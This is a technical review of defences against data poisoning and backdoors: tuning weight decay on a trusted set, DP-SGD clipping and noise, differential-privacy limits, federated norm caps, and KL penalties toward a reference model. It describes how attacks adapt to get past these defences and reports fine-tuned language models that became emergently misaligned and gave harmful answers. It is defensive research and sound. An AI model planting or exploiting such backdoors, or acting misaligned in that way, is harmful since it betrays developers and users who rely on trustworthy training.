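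Random errors largely cancel out, unlike errors chosen by an attacker. Suppose that 5% of 10,000 examples in the one-weight model are off by 9. If each error is equally likely to be positive or negative, the errors typically shift the mean by 0.02. If an attacker makes them all positive, they shift it by 0.45. With a million examples and the same 5%, the random shift falls to 0.002, while the attacker's stays at 0.45. The penalty divides both shifts by the same factor, so it does not make the attacker's errors cancel out.

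The same difference appears in classification. If random noise flips 20% of labels, the correct label is still the most common one for every kind of input, so a model that ignores isolated exceptions will recover it. A backdoor attacker concentrates the wrong labels on inputs that contain the trigger. The attacker's label is then the most common one among those inputs, and often the only one, so more data of the same kind makes the false pattern clearer. Hu, Li and Yu's theorem also takes the inputs as given, but many attackers can choose them.

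### Choosing λ with a trusted set

Developers usually choose λ by cross-validation. They split the data into parts, train on all but one, and keep the λ that gives the lowest error on the part left out. This fails with poisoned data because every part contains poison, so a model that has learned the planted pattern scores well on the part left out. Choosing λ once on an old clean dataset also fails, because clean data need little regularisation, so the chosen λ is small and stays small when an attack begins.

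Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, studied a third option, keeping a small trusted set out of training and using it only to choose λ. They were responding to a 2015 study in which Xiao and colleagues found linear classifiers very vulnerable to poisoning under each of the usual penalties, but kept λ the same regardless of the share of poisoned data.

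To test the idea in the worst case, they gave the attacker full knowledge of the model, the training data and the trusted set. The attacker can't change the trusted examples but can design the poison around them. Attacker and defender then pull the same quantity, the loss on the trusted set, in opposite directions:

min over λ, max over poison: L_trusted(w*), where w* minimises L_train(w) + (λ/2) · ‖w‖²

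The training set in the second expression includes the poison. The penalty is weight decay, so the anchor is zero. The optimisation is nested because evaluating any choice of λ and poison in the outer problem requires solving the inner problem, which is training the model. Solving this exactly is infeasible, so the team approximated the solution as follows.

1. Copy a batch of training examples at random, flip their labels, and put the copies in place of other training examples. The labels then stay fixed, and the attacker works only on the images.
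2. Pick a starting value for λ.
3. Train the model from fresh weights for a set number of steps on the mixture of clean and poisoned data.
4. Compute the loss on the trusted set. Then work backwards through the training steps to find how that loss would change with each pixel of each poisoned image, and with λ.
5. Adjust the pixels to raise the loss, keeping them within the valid range, and adjust λ to lower it.
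6. Return to step 3, and stop after 120 to 180 rounds.

To reach higher shares of poison, the team froze the finished batch, reset λ and started on another.

The one-weight model shows why step 5 moves λ in a useful direction. Suppose the anchor is 0.9, λ is 1 and the trusted value is 1. Training on clean data then gives a weight of 0.95, which is too low. A larger λ would lower it further, so step 5 reduces λ. With 5% poison the weight is 1.175, which is too high, so step 5 raises λ.

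### What re-tuning achieved

The 2023 experiments used three tasks with two classes each: handwritten 0s and 8s from MNIST, trousers and pullovers from Fashion-MNIST, and aeroplanes and frogs from CIFAR-10. Each had 5,000 training images and a trusted set of 500, or 1,000 for CIFAR-10. The attacker replaced between 0% and 35% of the training images. The models were logistic regression, a linear classifier, and neural networks with two hidden layers and either 25,393 or 198,785 parameters. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues averaged over ten random splits of the data and published the errors as curves. For logistic regression, the curves show this pattern:

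| How λ was set | Error without poison | Error as poison rises to 35% |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Low | Rises steeply |
| Cross-validation on clean data | Low | Rises steeply |
| Fixed at a large value (1,000, or 10,000 for CIFAR-10) | Higher, most of all on CIFAR-10 | Rises moderately |
| Re-tuned on the trusted set | About as low as with no penalty | Rises moderately, ending near the large fixed value |

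The neural networks gave similar results, though the team left out cross-validation because it would have taken too long. Re-tuning helped the networks more than it helped logistic regression, probably because a more flexible model gives the attacker more ways to manipulate it. On clean data, the re-tuned networks had a lower error than those with no penalty or a large fixed one.

In an earlier version of the study, *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* (2020), Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues trained a network with 266,433 parameters to tell dogs from fish, using 512 training examples and 171 trusted ones. With λ fixed at about 0.0003, test error rose to 12% when 16.6% of the training data were poisoned. When they re-tuned λ, the error rose moderately and levelled off once about 10% of the training data were poisoned.

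The re-tuned λ grew with the share of poisoned data and then levelled off. A developer who re-tunes λ at every update could therefore treat a sudden jump as a warning to inspect the new data, although a drop in data quality without an attack might also cause one. When each layer of the network had its own λ, the values for the later layers rose first, which suggests that the attack mainly affected those layers. However, a single λ for the whole network gave nearly the same error. Replacing the squared penalty with an L1 penalty, which uses the absolute size of the weights, also made little difference to the error.

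With re-tuning, smaller trusted sets gave lower test error on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, while larger ones did so on CIFAR-10. This is partly because the attacker was optimising against the same set. Poison designed around a few trusted images may fit those images too closely and do less harm elsewhere. A real attacker who never sees the trusted set gets no such benefit from a large one, so the result isn't a reason to keep the set small. A small set also gives an imprecise measure of error. With 500 examples and a true error of 3%, the measured error is typically off by about 0.8 percentage points, so small differences between values of λ may be due to chance.

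### Evidence that a stronger penalty can make things worse

Five years earlier, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018). They attacked a linear spam classifier trained on the Enron emails, adding poison equal to 3% of the clean data. The classifier was a support vector machine, which tries to leave a margin between the two classes. The defender first ran a filter that discarded the most unusual 5% of each class, and the attacker designed the poison to get past it. The strongest attack raised test error from 3% to 24%.

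In one experiment the attacker prepared poison for λ = 0.09, and the defender trained with values from 0.009 to 0.9. When the defender also filtered out emails far from their class average, test error generally rose with λ, by an amount that depended on the attack. One attack, which adjusted the poison by following the gradient of the test loss, caused at least 18% error at λ = 0.09 and under 10% at 0.009. Another, which picked a set of bad weights and then looked for poison that would lead training to them, caused about 24% error at 0.09 and 22% at 0.009.

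A second filter discarded emails that a preliminary model fitted badly. With this filter, a larger λ could help the defender, because it changed the preliminary model so that the filter caught poison it would otherwise have missed. But as λ rose above 0.09, the attack based on bad weights at first did more damage.

Koh and colleagues attribute the harm to underfitting. A heavily penalised model can't fit the clean and the poisoned examples at once, and the resulting compromise makes its predictions on ordinary emails less accurate. They suggest that defenders might want less regularisation than they would otherwise use.

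A constructed example with two features shows how this can happen. The classifier predicts the sign of θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ and uses the same loss as a support vector machine, max(0, 1 − y(θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂)), where the label y is +1 or −1. Ordinary positive examples lie at (1, 0). The attacker controls 20% of the data and places examples at (−5, 1), also labelled positive. The negative examples, both ordinary and poisoned, are mirror images of these. With λ = 0.01, training ends at weights of 1 and 6. The large second weight lets the model fit the poison and still classify every ordinary example correctly. With λ = 0.5, the penalty keeps the second weight too small for that. Training ends at weights of about −0.13 and 0.35, and the model gets every ordinary example wrong.

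The example also suggests that the finding may not carry over to backdoors. When the model stores the poison as an exception, an attacker who wants general damage gains nothing, but a backdoor attacker gets exactly what they want. Raising λ can therefore increase general damage while weakening a backdoor. Both Koh et al. and Carnerero-Cano et al. tested only general damage.

### How far the two results can be reconciled

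Tuning explains part of the disagreement. Koh and colleagues reported the error at each λ but did not use trusted data to choose among them. A defender with a trusted set would have seen the error rise with λ and picked a small value, so re-tuning would have avoided the extra harm. But even the best λ they tested, the smallest, gave little protection, since the stronger attack still produced 22% error, compared with 3% on clean data.

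The filter probably matters too. A penalty helps most against extreme examples that would pull the weights a long way. In the Enron experiment, the filter had already removed those, and the remaining poisoned examples looked ordinary and did their damage through their combined effect. The re-tuning experiments had no filter and restricted the poison only to valid pixel values. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues say that the results can't be compared directly because the attackers faced different constraints.

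The attackers also had different information about λ. In the re-tuning experiments, the attacker kept adapting the poison as λ changed, which makes the penalty's success more convincing. On Enron, the attacker prepared for one value of λ and the defender used another. This mismatch usually favours the defender, so it can't explain why error still rose at larger values. It may explain why the weaker attack lost so much of its effect at λ = 0.009.

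The choice of data may explain more of the disagreement than any of these. When Koh and colleagues tried the weaker of the two attacks on handwritten 1s and 7s, the same 3% of poison had no appreciable effect. They suspect the Enron emails are easier to attack because the emails have more features and their two classes overlap more. The re-tuning experiments used only images, and most of their poison shares were well above 3%. Nobody in either study re-tuned λ on text with a filter in place, and that experiment would show whether the disagreement comes from the method or the data.

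A third study shows that weight regularisation can also fail when the attacker aims to shrink a classifier's certified radius, the distance within which no change to the input can alter the prediction. In *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020) added imperceptible noise to the training images of one class, left the labels correct, and reduced that class's average certified radius by more than 30%. They report that the poison remained effective when the victim added weight regularisation.

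They also show that testing a defence against an attacker who hasn't prepared for it can be misleading. Poison designed against ordinary training cut accuracy on the target class of CIFAR-10 from 92.7% to 0.4%. When the victim instead trained on images with added random noise, the same poison left accuracy at 88.4%, compared with 88.8% on clean data. Poison designed for the noisy training did reduce the certified radius. A penalty that stops a standard attack may likewise fail against an attack designed for it.

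### Setting λ in practice

A developer who only wants to choose λ can skip the attacker's half of the nested optimisation, since any poison is already in the data. The developer only needs to train with several values of λ, each perhaps three times the last, and compare the loss on the trusted set. The range should include zero, because the Enron results show that the best penalty may be very weak. The developer should also train a model on the trusted set alone. If that model does as well as the others, the untrusted data aren't worth the risk.

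λ needs to be re-tuned when the data change. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021), in *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters*, recommend doing this regularly for any organisation that trains on data it can't fully trust. A λ chosen for one model is a poor guide to the right λ for another. In their experiments, the chosen λ was far larger for the task with more features.

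This procedure misses backdoors, as ordinary tests do, because the trusted set doesn't contain the trigger. Tuning would lead to the small λ that suits clean data, and the backdoor would survive. To account for this, the developer can plant a harmless trigger of their own in a copy of the training data, at the largest share of poison they want to withstand. They then look for the smallest λ at which that trigger stops working and check how much that λ reduces performance on the trusted set.

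The formula s/(s + λ) gives a starting value of λ for the search. If a signal appears in a share s of the examples, limiting it to a fraction q of its full strength requires a λ of at least s(1/q − 1). For a trigger in 0.1% of examples and a target of one tenth, the minimum λ is 0.009. With that λ, the model learns 92% of a legitimate signal that appears in 10% of the examples, but only 53% of one that appears in 1%. The developer still has to test the planted trigger at that value.

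The other reason for caution is the small scale of the re-tuning experiments. They date from 2020 to 2023, and their largest network had fewer than 270,000 parameters. Flynn and colleagues' 2026 analysis deals with backdoors, but it treats λ as given instead of tuning it. All of this work penalises distance from zero, so it tests weight decay and not L2-SP or EWC, although the tuning method would work with any anchor.

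The backward pass in step 4 would be hard to apply to a language model because, in its plain form, it stores the weights after every training step. For a model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each, 700 steps would take nearly 10 terabytes, though some variants avoid storing all the weights. Training a few copies with different values of λ is simpler, and often feasible for fine-tuning.

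## Capping what each training example can change

A penalty on total distance applies to the whole model's movement, regardless of which examples caused it. A developer can also limit how far any single example moves the weights at each step. The usual tool is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which researchers designed to stop a model from revealing whether a particular person's record was in its training data. It may also help against poisoned data, because both problems call for limiting the influence of any one record.

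### One step of DP-SGD

*Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020) describes DP-SGD as a modification of ordinary gradient descent that clips gradients to a maximum length C and adds noise in proportion to C. One step on a batch of B examples goes as follows.

1. Compute the gradient gᵢ of each example separately.
2. Scale down any gradient longer than C, using ĝᵢ = gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖).
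3. Average the clipped gradients over the batch.
4. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC/B to every coordinate of the average. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
5. Multiply the result by the learning rate η and subtract it from the weights.

Clipping shortens any gradient longer than C to length C and keeps its direction. With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8), while (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5, stays as it is.

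Computing every example's gradient separately is slow, so many training programs clip only the average gradient of the batch. This does not limit how much of the update can come from one example. Suppose a batch of 100 contains one poisoned example with a gradient of length 100, which contributes 1.0 to the average, and the clean examples together contribute 0.3 in a perpendicular direction. Clipping the average to length 1 only reduces the poisoned example's contribution to 0.96, while clipping each example's gradient to length 1 before averaging reduces it to 0.01.

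### Where clipping works and where it only delays

In the one-weight model from earlier, an example's gradient is its distance from w, so clipping limits how far an extreme value can move w at each step. The table shows the value w reaches after enough training steps without noise. The correct value is 1 in every row except the last.

| Data | Mean of the data | Penalty, λ = 4, anchor 0.9 | Clipping, C = 1 |
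|---|---|---|---|
| 5% poison with the value 10 | 1.45 | 1.01 | 1.05 |
| 20% poison with the value 10 | 2.80 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| 20% poison with the value 100 | 20.80 | 4.88 | 1.25 |
| Clean, but the truth has moved to 3 | 3.00 | 1.32 | 3.00 |

Clipping works well here because the clean examples pull w back more strongly as it rises above 1, until their pull balances the capped pull of the poison. In the first row, this happens when 0.95 · (w − 1) = 0.05. An attacker gains nothing by making the poisoned values more extreme, and clipping still allows a real change that all the data support.

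Clean examples counteract a backdoor much less, because they lack the trigger. In the first section's example, a weight started at 0 and each poisoned example pulled it towards 1. With clipping at C = 0.1, ten appearances move the weight to 0.10 instead of 0.65, and thirty move it to 0.30 instead of 0.96. Clipping only slows the backdoor, since the weight reaches 0.90 after ninety appearances and still approaches 1 with more.

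### A limit on the poison's total push

Under plain gradient descent, one appearance of one example contributes at most ηC/B to the movement of the weights. If N poisoned examples each appear E times, their direct contribution is therefore at most

η · C · N · E / B

With a learning rate of 0.1, C = 1, 50 poisoned examples seen 20 times each and batches of 100, the limit is 0.1 × 1 × 1,000 / 100 = 1.0. Planting 500 examples instead of 50 raises the limit to 10, as does training for 200 passes instead of 20. If the attacker alters existing examples instead of adding new ones, the difference from a clean run can be twice as large, because the original examples' contributions also disappear.

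How much protection a limit of 1.0 gives depends on how far the weights must move to store the backdoor. For a dataset of 10,000 examples, the same formula gives a total limit of 200, so the poison's limit is 0.5% of the total, the same as its share of the data. But the poisoned examples move the weights closer to their limit than clean ones do, because their gradients cancel out less.

The formula does not include the size of the clean dataset. If the learning rate and batch size stay fixed, clipping may raise the number of poisoned documents an attack needs, but there is no apparent reason it would make that number grow with the dataset. A penalty with a fixed λ might make it grow (see the second section).

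### What the limit leaves out

The formula includes only the poison's own updates. Once poison has moved the weights, later clean examples produce different gradients, which can shrink or enlarge the displacement. If each later step enlarged it by 0.1%, a displacement of 1.0 would grow to 2.7 over 1,000 steps. Clean examples always shrink the displacement in the one-weight model, but this isn't guaranteed in a deep network.

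The limit also depends on the optimiser. Momentum, which adds a decaying sum of past gradients to each step, multiplies the limit by 10 at its common setting of 0.9. Adam, an optimiser widely used for language models, divides each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's gradients. If a weight receives a gradient only when the trigger appears, one appearance late in training eventually moves that weight by about 32 times the learning rate at Adam's usual settings. The movement is the same whether the gradient was 10 or 0.1, so clipping has almost no effect on that weight. Noise restores some of clipping's effect, because it keeps the recent gradient size from falling close to zero.

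### From a cap on steps to a cap on distance

If each gradient has length at most C, so does their average. Ignoring noise, each step of plain gradient descent therefore moves the weights by at most ηC, and after T steps they are within ηCT of where they started. In the example above, 20 passes over 10,000 examples in batches of 100 take 2,000 steps, so the weights stay within 200 of the start.

Limiting the distance from the starting weights anchors the model to prior knowledge only if training starts from a trusted model rather than random weights. Nothing pulls the weights back towards that model, so every extra pass over the data loosens the limit. A developer who doubles the number of training steps has to halve C or the learning rate to keep the same bound.

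### The gradient-shaping experiments

Hong and colleagues proposed DP-SGD as a general defence against poison and called the idea gradient shaping. They expected clipping to reduce the difference in length between poisoned and clean gradients, and noise to reduce the difference in direction. They often used too little noise for any meaningful privacy guarantee, because they only wanted to stop poison without losing too much accuracy. They reported this loss as a share of the model's clean accuracy, so a 15% loss would take a model from 80% accuracy to 68%.

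Their tests of general damage used a linear classifier that distinguished dresses from coats in Fashion-MNIST. With randomly mislabelled examples equal to 40% of the clean data, the classifier lost 2.8% of its accuracy under ordinary training and 1.1% with C = 4. Adding noise made the result worse.

Clipping did not stop a stronger attack that Steinhardt and colleagues designed in 2017. The attack reduced the classifier's accuracy by 17.8% without clipping and by 21.7% with C = 2. Its 4,320 poisoned examples were copies of three images, one repeated 3,970 times. Hong and colleagues consider such poison unrealistic, and a filter for duplicates would remove it. But a cap on single examples works badly against repetition, and an attacker can vary the copies enough to get past a simple filter.

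They also tested targeted errors. The attacker knew the whole model and slightly altered a correctly labelled example so that, after retraining, the model would misclassify one chosen test item. The team tried up to 100 candidate poisons for each target and counted a success if any one of them worked at any point during retraining, which favours the attacker. Without a defence, a single poisoned example succeeded against 47% of targets on Purchase-100, a set of shopping records in 100 customer types, and against 50% on CIFAR-10. The defended models did better:

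| Model and data | Success with clipping alone | Accuracy lost | Success with clipping and noise | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, Purchase-100 | 9.33% | Under 10% | 8.97% | Under 10% |
| Small neural network, Fashion-MNIST | 1.33% | 4% | 0% | Under 10% |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 21.00% | 48% | 21.21% | 15% |

The defence stopped the attack completely only on Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the hardest of the three tasks, a fifth of the attacks still worked, and the model lost 15% of its accuracy even under the less damaging setting.

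When the attacker could use several poisoned examples against the linear model, clipping alone never brought the attack's success rate below 94%. Reducing C 80-fold, from 8 to 0.1, raised the average number of poisons needed only about fivefold, from 1.08 to 5.43. This is much less than the formula for the poison's push might suggest, probably because a very small C clips nearly every gradient, including clean ones. Beyond that point, reducing C further slows training as a whole without reducing the poison's share of each step.

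Heavy noise did stop these attacks. With σ = 0.4, success against the linear model fell to 7% and the attacker needed 27.5 poisoned examples on average, but the model lost 75% of its accuracy. With σ = 1, no attacks on a neural network succeeded, but the network lost 61% of its accuracy. Hong and colleagues explain that the noise stays the same size throughout training while the gradients shrink, so late in training the noise overwhelms the signal the model still has to learn from. They suggest scaling the noise to the recent average gradient, which would give up the privacy guarantee.

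Noise masks the effect of one poisoned example more easily than the effect of many. In the earlier example with 2,000 steps, noise with σ = 1 typically shifts the weights by 0.045 along any given direction. One poisoned example seen 20 times can shift them by at most 0.02, which is less than the noise. Fifty such examples can shift them by up to 1.0, and the noise would need a σ of about 22 to match that.

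### Clipping during retraining only

Training a large model from scratch with DP-SGD often takes too much compute, so Hong and colleagues also tried using it in only one stage of training. They trained the linear Purchase-100 model on clean data and then retrained it with poison added. The defended stages used C = 4 and σ = 0.01.

| First training | Retraining | Success, one poison | Success, several poisons | Average poisons needed |
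|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 46.58% | 100% | 1.79 |
| Ordinary | Clipping and noise | 17.81% | 61.64% | 2.47 |
| Clipping and noise | Ordinary | 16.67% | 100% | 3.47 |

The test in the middle row is the closest of these to anchored updating, since it starts from a clean model and limits how much each example can change it. It protects usefully against one poison but much less against several. More surprisingly, the last row shows that the model resisted a single poison about as well when only its first training had used the defence. Hong and colleagues conclude that anyone who distributes a model for others to adapt should train it with the defence. All these runs used Adam, so the distance limits derived above don't apply to them directly.

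### Backdoors

Clipping may work less well against backdoors than against other kinds of poison. When Hong and colleagues retrained a network on images with a trigger patch, the poisoned gradients were at first much larger than the clean ones, but the difference shrank as the network learned the trigger. Clipping therefore has most of its effect early in training.

Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023), in *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, tested the defence on a common kind of backdoor. They stamped a small patch on half the images of one class, about 5% of the training set, and labelled them as another class. For CIFAR-10 they used a feature extractor pretrained on ImageNet and trained only the final layer. Without DP-SGD, the model had 91.24% clean accuracy and the backdoor worked 98.1% of the time. So freezing a pretrained extractor does not by itself protect against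 a backdoor. The experiments by Lu and colleagues in the second section had left open whether it would.

With C fixed at 1.2, more noise lowered both attack success and clean accuracy. Plain gradient descent resisted the backdoor better than RMSProp but lost slightly more accuracy. RMSProp, like Adam, rescales each weight's update, so this result fits the argument that rescaling weakens the cap.

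Researchers disagree about how much differential privacy itself protects against poisoned data. Razmi and colleagues describe an objection by Jagielski and Oprea that it is no defence, and that any protection may come from settings other than the noise. *SoK* (2023), a survey of how machine-learning defences interact, likewise cites evidence that the improvement depends on the choice of clipping and noise settings. The label-flipping result supports the objection, since clipping helped there and noise didn't, but the results for attacks with several poisons are evidence against it.

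Razmi and colleagues also tested PATE, which limits each example's influence without clipping. The developer splits the data among many separately trained "teacher" models and trains a final model on their noisy majority votes, so each example can affect only one teacher. They found PATE effective against their backdoor and attribute this to the splitting. However, poison repeated across examples can reach many teachers, and training them all takes a lot of compute.

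A method that needs less computation adds noise only to the labels, to weaken the link between the trigger and the attacker's label. One version, ALIBI, removed the backdoor when little of the data was poisoned and kept higher accuracy than any other method in the comparison. Another, LP-2ST, did better against larger shares of poisoned data when the privacy setting was strict.

### Attacks that allow for the cap

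An attacker who knows about clipping can design poison with small gradients. Ali, Nepal and colleagues (2020) tested this in *HaS-Nets* on Fashion-MNIST, with 600 poisoned images, C = 4 and σ = 0.01. An ordinary backdoor succeeded 10–20% of the time against a simple network. When the poisoned images had softened labels, which give the attacker's class less than full confidence, success rose to 63%. This is probably because a softened label produces a smaller gradient, so clipping removes less of it.

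The result did not hold for a convolutional network, where the ordinary backdoor worked better than the softened one. The cap leaves short gradients unchanged, but noise hides them more easily. With σ = 1, the defence worked when 1% of the data were poisoned, but at 3% the attack succeeded 85.9% of the time. In this test, then, the attacker could overcome the defence by adding more poison, without any special design. At the two highest noise levels, clean accuracy fell from 91.1% to between 81% and 86%.

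The targeted attack in *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) relies on the direction of the poisoned gradients, which clipping does not change. It altered 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images almost invisibly and made a newly trained network misclassify a chosen image about 90% of the time. Reducing the success rate below 15% required enough noise to lower clean accuracy by more than 20 points. When Geiping and colleagues let the attacker prepare for the clipping and noise, the attack became more effective again, though they reported this recovery only as a curve. They also clipped each batch's gradient instead of each example's, so their results are better evidence about noise than about a per-example cap.

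In the same study, random shifts, crops and flips of the training images cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 32.5%, but it rose to 91.25% when the attacker allowed for those changes. This matters because *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, points to such data augmentation as a defence that does not reduce accuracy.

### Choosing C and σ

A sensible starting point for C is the typical length of a clean gradient. Hong and colleagues chose values around the median length they saw in training. A developer with a trusted set can measure the typical length on that set, starting from the trusted model. Because gradients shrink as the model learns, a C that suits the first pass may clip almost nothing by the last, so the developer should repeat the measurement during training.

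The next step is to reduce C until performance on the trusted set starts to drop or almost every gradient is being clipped. The trusted set should include some rare cases, because an unusual but genuine example also has a long gradient, and clipping it from 10 to 1 removes nine tenths of its influence. It makes sense to add noise only after C is set, in small amounts, and to keep it only if it stops a planted test trigger that clipping alone does not.

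### The guarantee from differential privacy

Enough noise provides something that no experiment can, a limit that holds against every attack of a given size. Training is ε-differentially private if changing one example can raise the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε therefore means stronger privacy. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, turned this into a limit on poisoning. Let J be the attacker's expected cost, a number that is zero when the trained model does exactly what the attacker wants. If the attacker changes k examples, then

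J(poisoned) ≥ e^(−kε) · J(clean)

The proof changes the examples one at a time. Each change can reduce the cost by a factor of at most e^ε, so k changes can reduce it by a factor of at most e^(kε). The same reasoning limits the probability of a planted behaviour. Suppose clean training produces the behaviour by chance once in 1,000 runs, and ε = 0.1.

| Poisoned examples | Lowest possible cost to the attacker, compared with clean training | Highest possible chance of the behaviour |
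|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.11% |
| 10 | 37% | 0.27% |
| 50 | 0.7% | 15% |
| 250 | Practically zero | No limit |

At 250 poisoned examples, the number that worked in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments, the guarantee offers almost no protection. ε would have to be below 0.003, far below the 0.1 in the table, to ensure that 250 examples could not halve the attacker's cost. k counts every copy in the dataset, so a document planted 250 times counts as 250 examples. Repeated passes over the same document do not raise k, but they do raise ε unless the developer adds more noise.

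DP-SGD satisfies only a weaker condition, which allows an extra probability δ on top of the factor e^ε. For k changes, ε becomes kε and δ is multiplied by (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1), according to *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022). With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, 50 poisoned examples increase δ to 0.014, which raises the 15% in the table to about 16%. Ma and colleagues show that under this weaker condition the theory no longer rules out an attack that reduces the cost to zero.

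They tested their attacks on private versions of logistic and ridge regression, not on DP-SGD. In a small test with 317 examples and ε = 0.1, changing 10 examples did not significantly reduce the attacker's cost. In a test with 1,598 wines and ε = 1, changing 100 examples pushed a poor wine's predicted quality towards a high score. The attacks generally did less damage than the theoretical bound allows. Ma and colleagues note that their attacks may have been too weak, or that the bound may be loose because it ignores how the particular model learns.

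### Norm limits in federated learning

In federated learning, many parties train on their own data and send only weight updates to a central server, which averages them. The server cannot clip examples it never sees, so it limits the length of each party's whole update. If 100 parties take part in every round and each update has a maximum length of 1, three malicious parties can shift the average by at most 0.03 per round, or 1.5 over 50 rounds. They can reach that limit by sending full-length updates in the same direction every round. The privacy guarantee still applies, with k now the number of malicious parties, however many poisoned examples each one holds. An attacker who can register many false parties can raise k as easily as one who plants many documents.

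*Trustworthy Distributed AI Systems* (2024) reports that without noise, poisoned and honest updates form two distinct clusters at the server, and that adding noise narrows the difference and tends to reduce the harm from poisoned updates. But a server would use the distance between those clusters to identify and discard malicious updates, so noise may also make this filtering harder. The survey adds that attackers can tailor their poison to get around the noise.

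## Keeping the model's outputs close to a trusted reference model

An output penalty constrains a model's behaviour directly, whereas limits on weights and updates do so only indirectly. At each training step, the program runs the same text through the model being trained and a frozen reference model, then adds a penalty to the loss for any difference between their predictions.

### The KL penalty at one token

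A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the KL divergence between two models' predictions is

D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σ pᵢ · ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

Here p is the trained model's probabilities, q is the reference model's, and the sum runs over all tokens. The divergence is zero when p and q match. Training minimises the usual loss, −ln of the probability the trained model gives to the token in the training text, plus λ times the divergence.

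Suppose that after some question the reference model gives "No" 90%, "Perhaps" 9% and "Yes" 1%, and that training has moved the model to 50%, 5% and 45%. The divergence is

0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.05 · ln(0.05/0.09) + 0.45 · ln(0.45/0.01) = −0.29 − 0.03 + 1.71 = 1.39

Nearly all of the divergence comes from "Yes", a token with low probability under the reference model. If the same 44 points had gone to "Perhaps" instead, the divergence would be 0.63.

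If the training text always continues with "Yes", the move from 1% to 45% lowers the usual loss by 3.81. At λ = 0.1 the penalty costs only 0.14, so training keeps going. It stops where the two forces balance, which happens when

p · [ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(q/(1 − q))] = 1/λ

with p and q now standing for the two models' probabilities of the token in the training text. The table gives the solutions. Some programs measure the divergence the other way round, as D_KL(q ‖ p), and the balance is then at p = (1 + λq)/(1 + λ), a weighted average of the data and the reference model.

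| λ | Token the reference gives 1% | The same token, divergence reversed | Token the reference gives 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 91% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 | 28% | 51% | 66% |
| 10 | 6% | 10% | 36% |

The share of poison does not appear in either formula because each poisoned example adds to both the loss and the penalty, so its frequency cancels out. Extra copies would move the balance point under a weight penalty, but under an output penalty they only bring the model to it sooner. An output penalty therefore suppresses outputs that the reference model gives low probability, whether they are rare or common in the data. A rare but true fact is suppressed no more than a common one, provided the reference model already gives it some probability. This assumes that training can set the output for triggered inputs separately from all others, which is only roughly true of a real network.

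### Distance in weights and distance in outputs

If a model multiplies its input by ten weights in turn, each equal to 1, raising every weight to 1.1 moves the weights a Euclidean distance of only 0.32 but multiplies the output by 2.6.

Large changes in weights can also have no effect. Many networks contain units that pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. If the weight into such a unit rises from 1 to 10 and the weight out of it falls from 1 to 0.1, the weights move a distance of about 9 but the output stays the same. A weight penalty grows with the square of the distance, so it would penalise this harmless change about 800 times as heavily as the harmful one above, while an output penalty would be unaffected by it.

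However, an output penalty only covers the inputs on which it is computed, usually just the training examples. Consider a model with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where both weights start at 0. The only training input is (1, 1), with a target output of 1, and the reference model's output is 0. With squared distance in place of KL divergence and λ = 1, the output on the training input ends at 0.5 instead of 1. On the input (5, 5), which the penalty doesn't cover, the output moves from 0 to 2.5, compared with 5 without the penalty. The penalty halves the change on this unseen input too, but it doesn't limit how large such a change can be.

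### A test on emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to write code with hidden security flaws, and the model began giving harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. This is called emergent misalignment, and the main issue here is whether a penalty on training inputs also protects other inputs. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to prevent emergent misalignment during fine-tuning, including a KL penalty.

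They fine-tuned two open chat models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on four datasets: one of the insecure code and three of subtly harmful answers to innocent questions about law, medicine and security. Each run trained a LoRA adapter with one pass over 5,400 examples. They got the reference model's outputs by switching the adapter off, so they didn't need a second copy of the model in memory. They computed the penalty only on the training data.

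The team then asked each model eight open-ended general questions in three formats. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The team measured narrow misalignment the same way, using 30 held-out questions from the same subject as the training data. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers without a defence and with a KL penalty at λ = 0.1.

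| Training data | 7B, general questions | 7B, same subject | 32B, general questions | 32B, same subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 → 0.4 | 51.6 → 25.7 | 4.2 → 0.0 | 56.7 → 23.2 |
| Legal | 25.3 → 2.2 | 22.7 → 8.7 | 40.8 → 5.8 | 31.3 → 7.7 |
| Medical | 19.8 → 1.6 | 51.7 → 35.8 | 35.4 → 2.5 | 64.3 → 37.7 |
| Security | 26.3 → 2.0 | 16.8 → 6.6 | 40.8 → 2.9 | 25.3 → 6.3 |

The penalty removed about 90% of the broad misalignment on the 7B model, even though it was never applied to general questions. It also made answers more coherent. After training on the legal data, 22.7% of the 7B model's general answers were incoherent without the penalty, compared with 2.3% with it.

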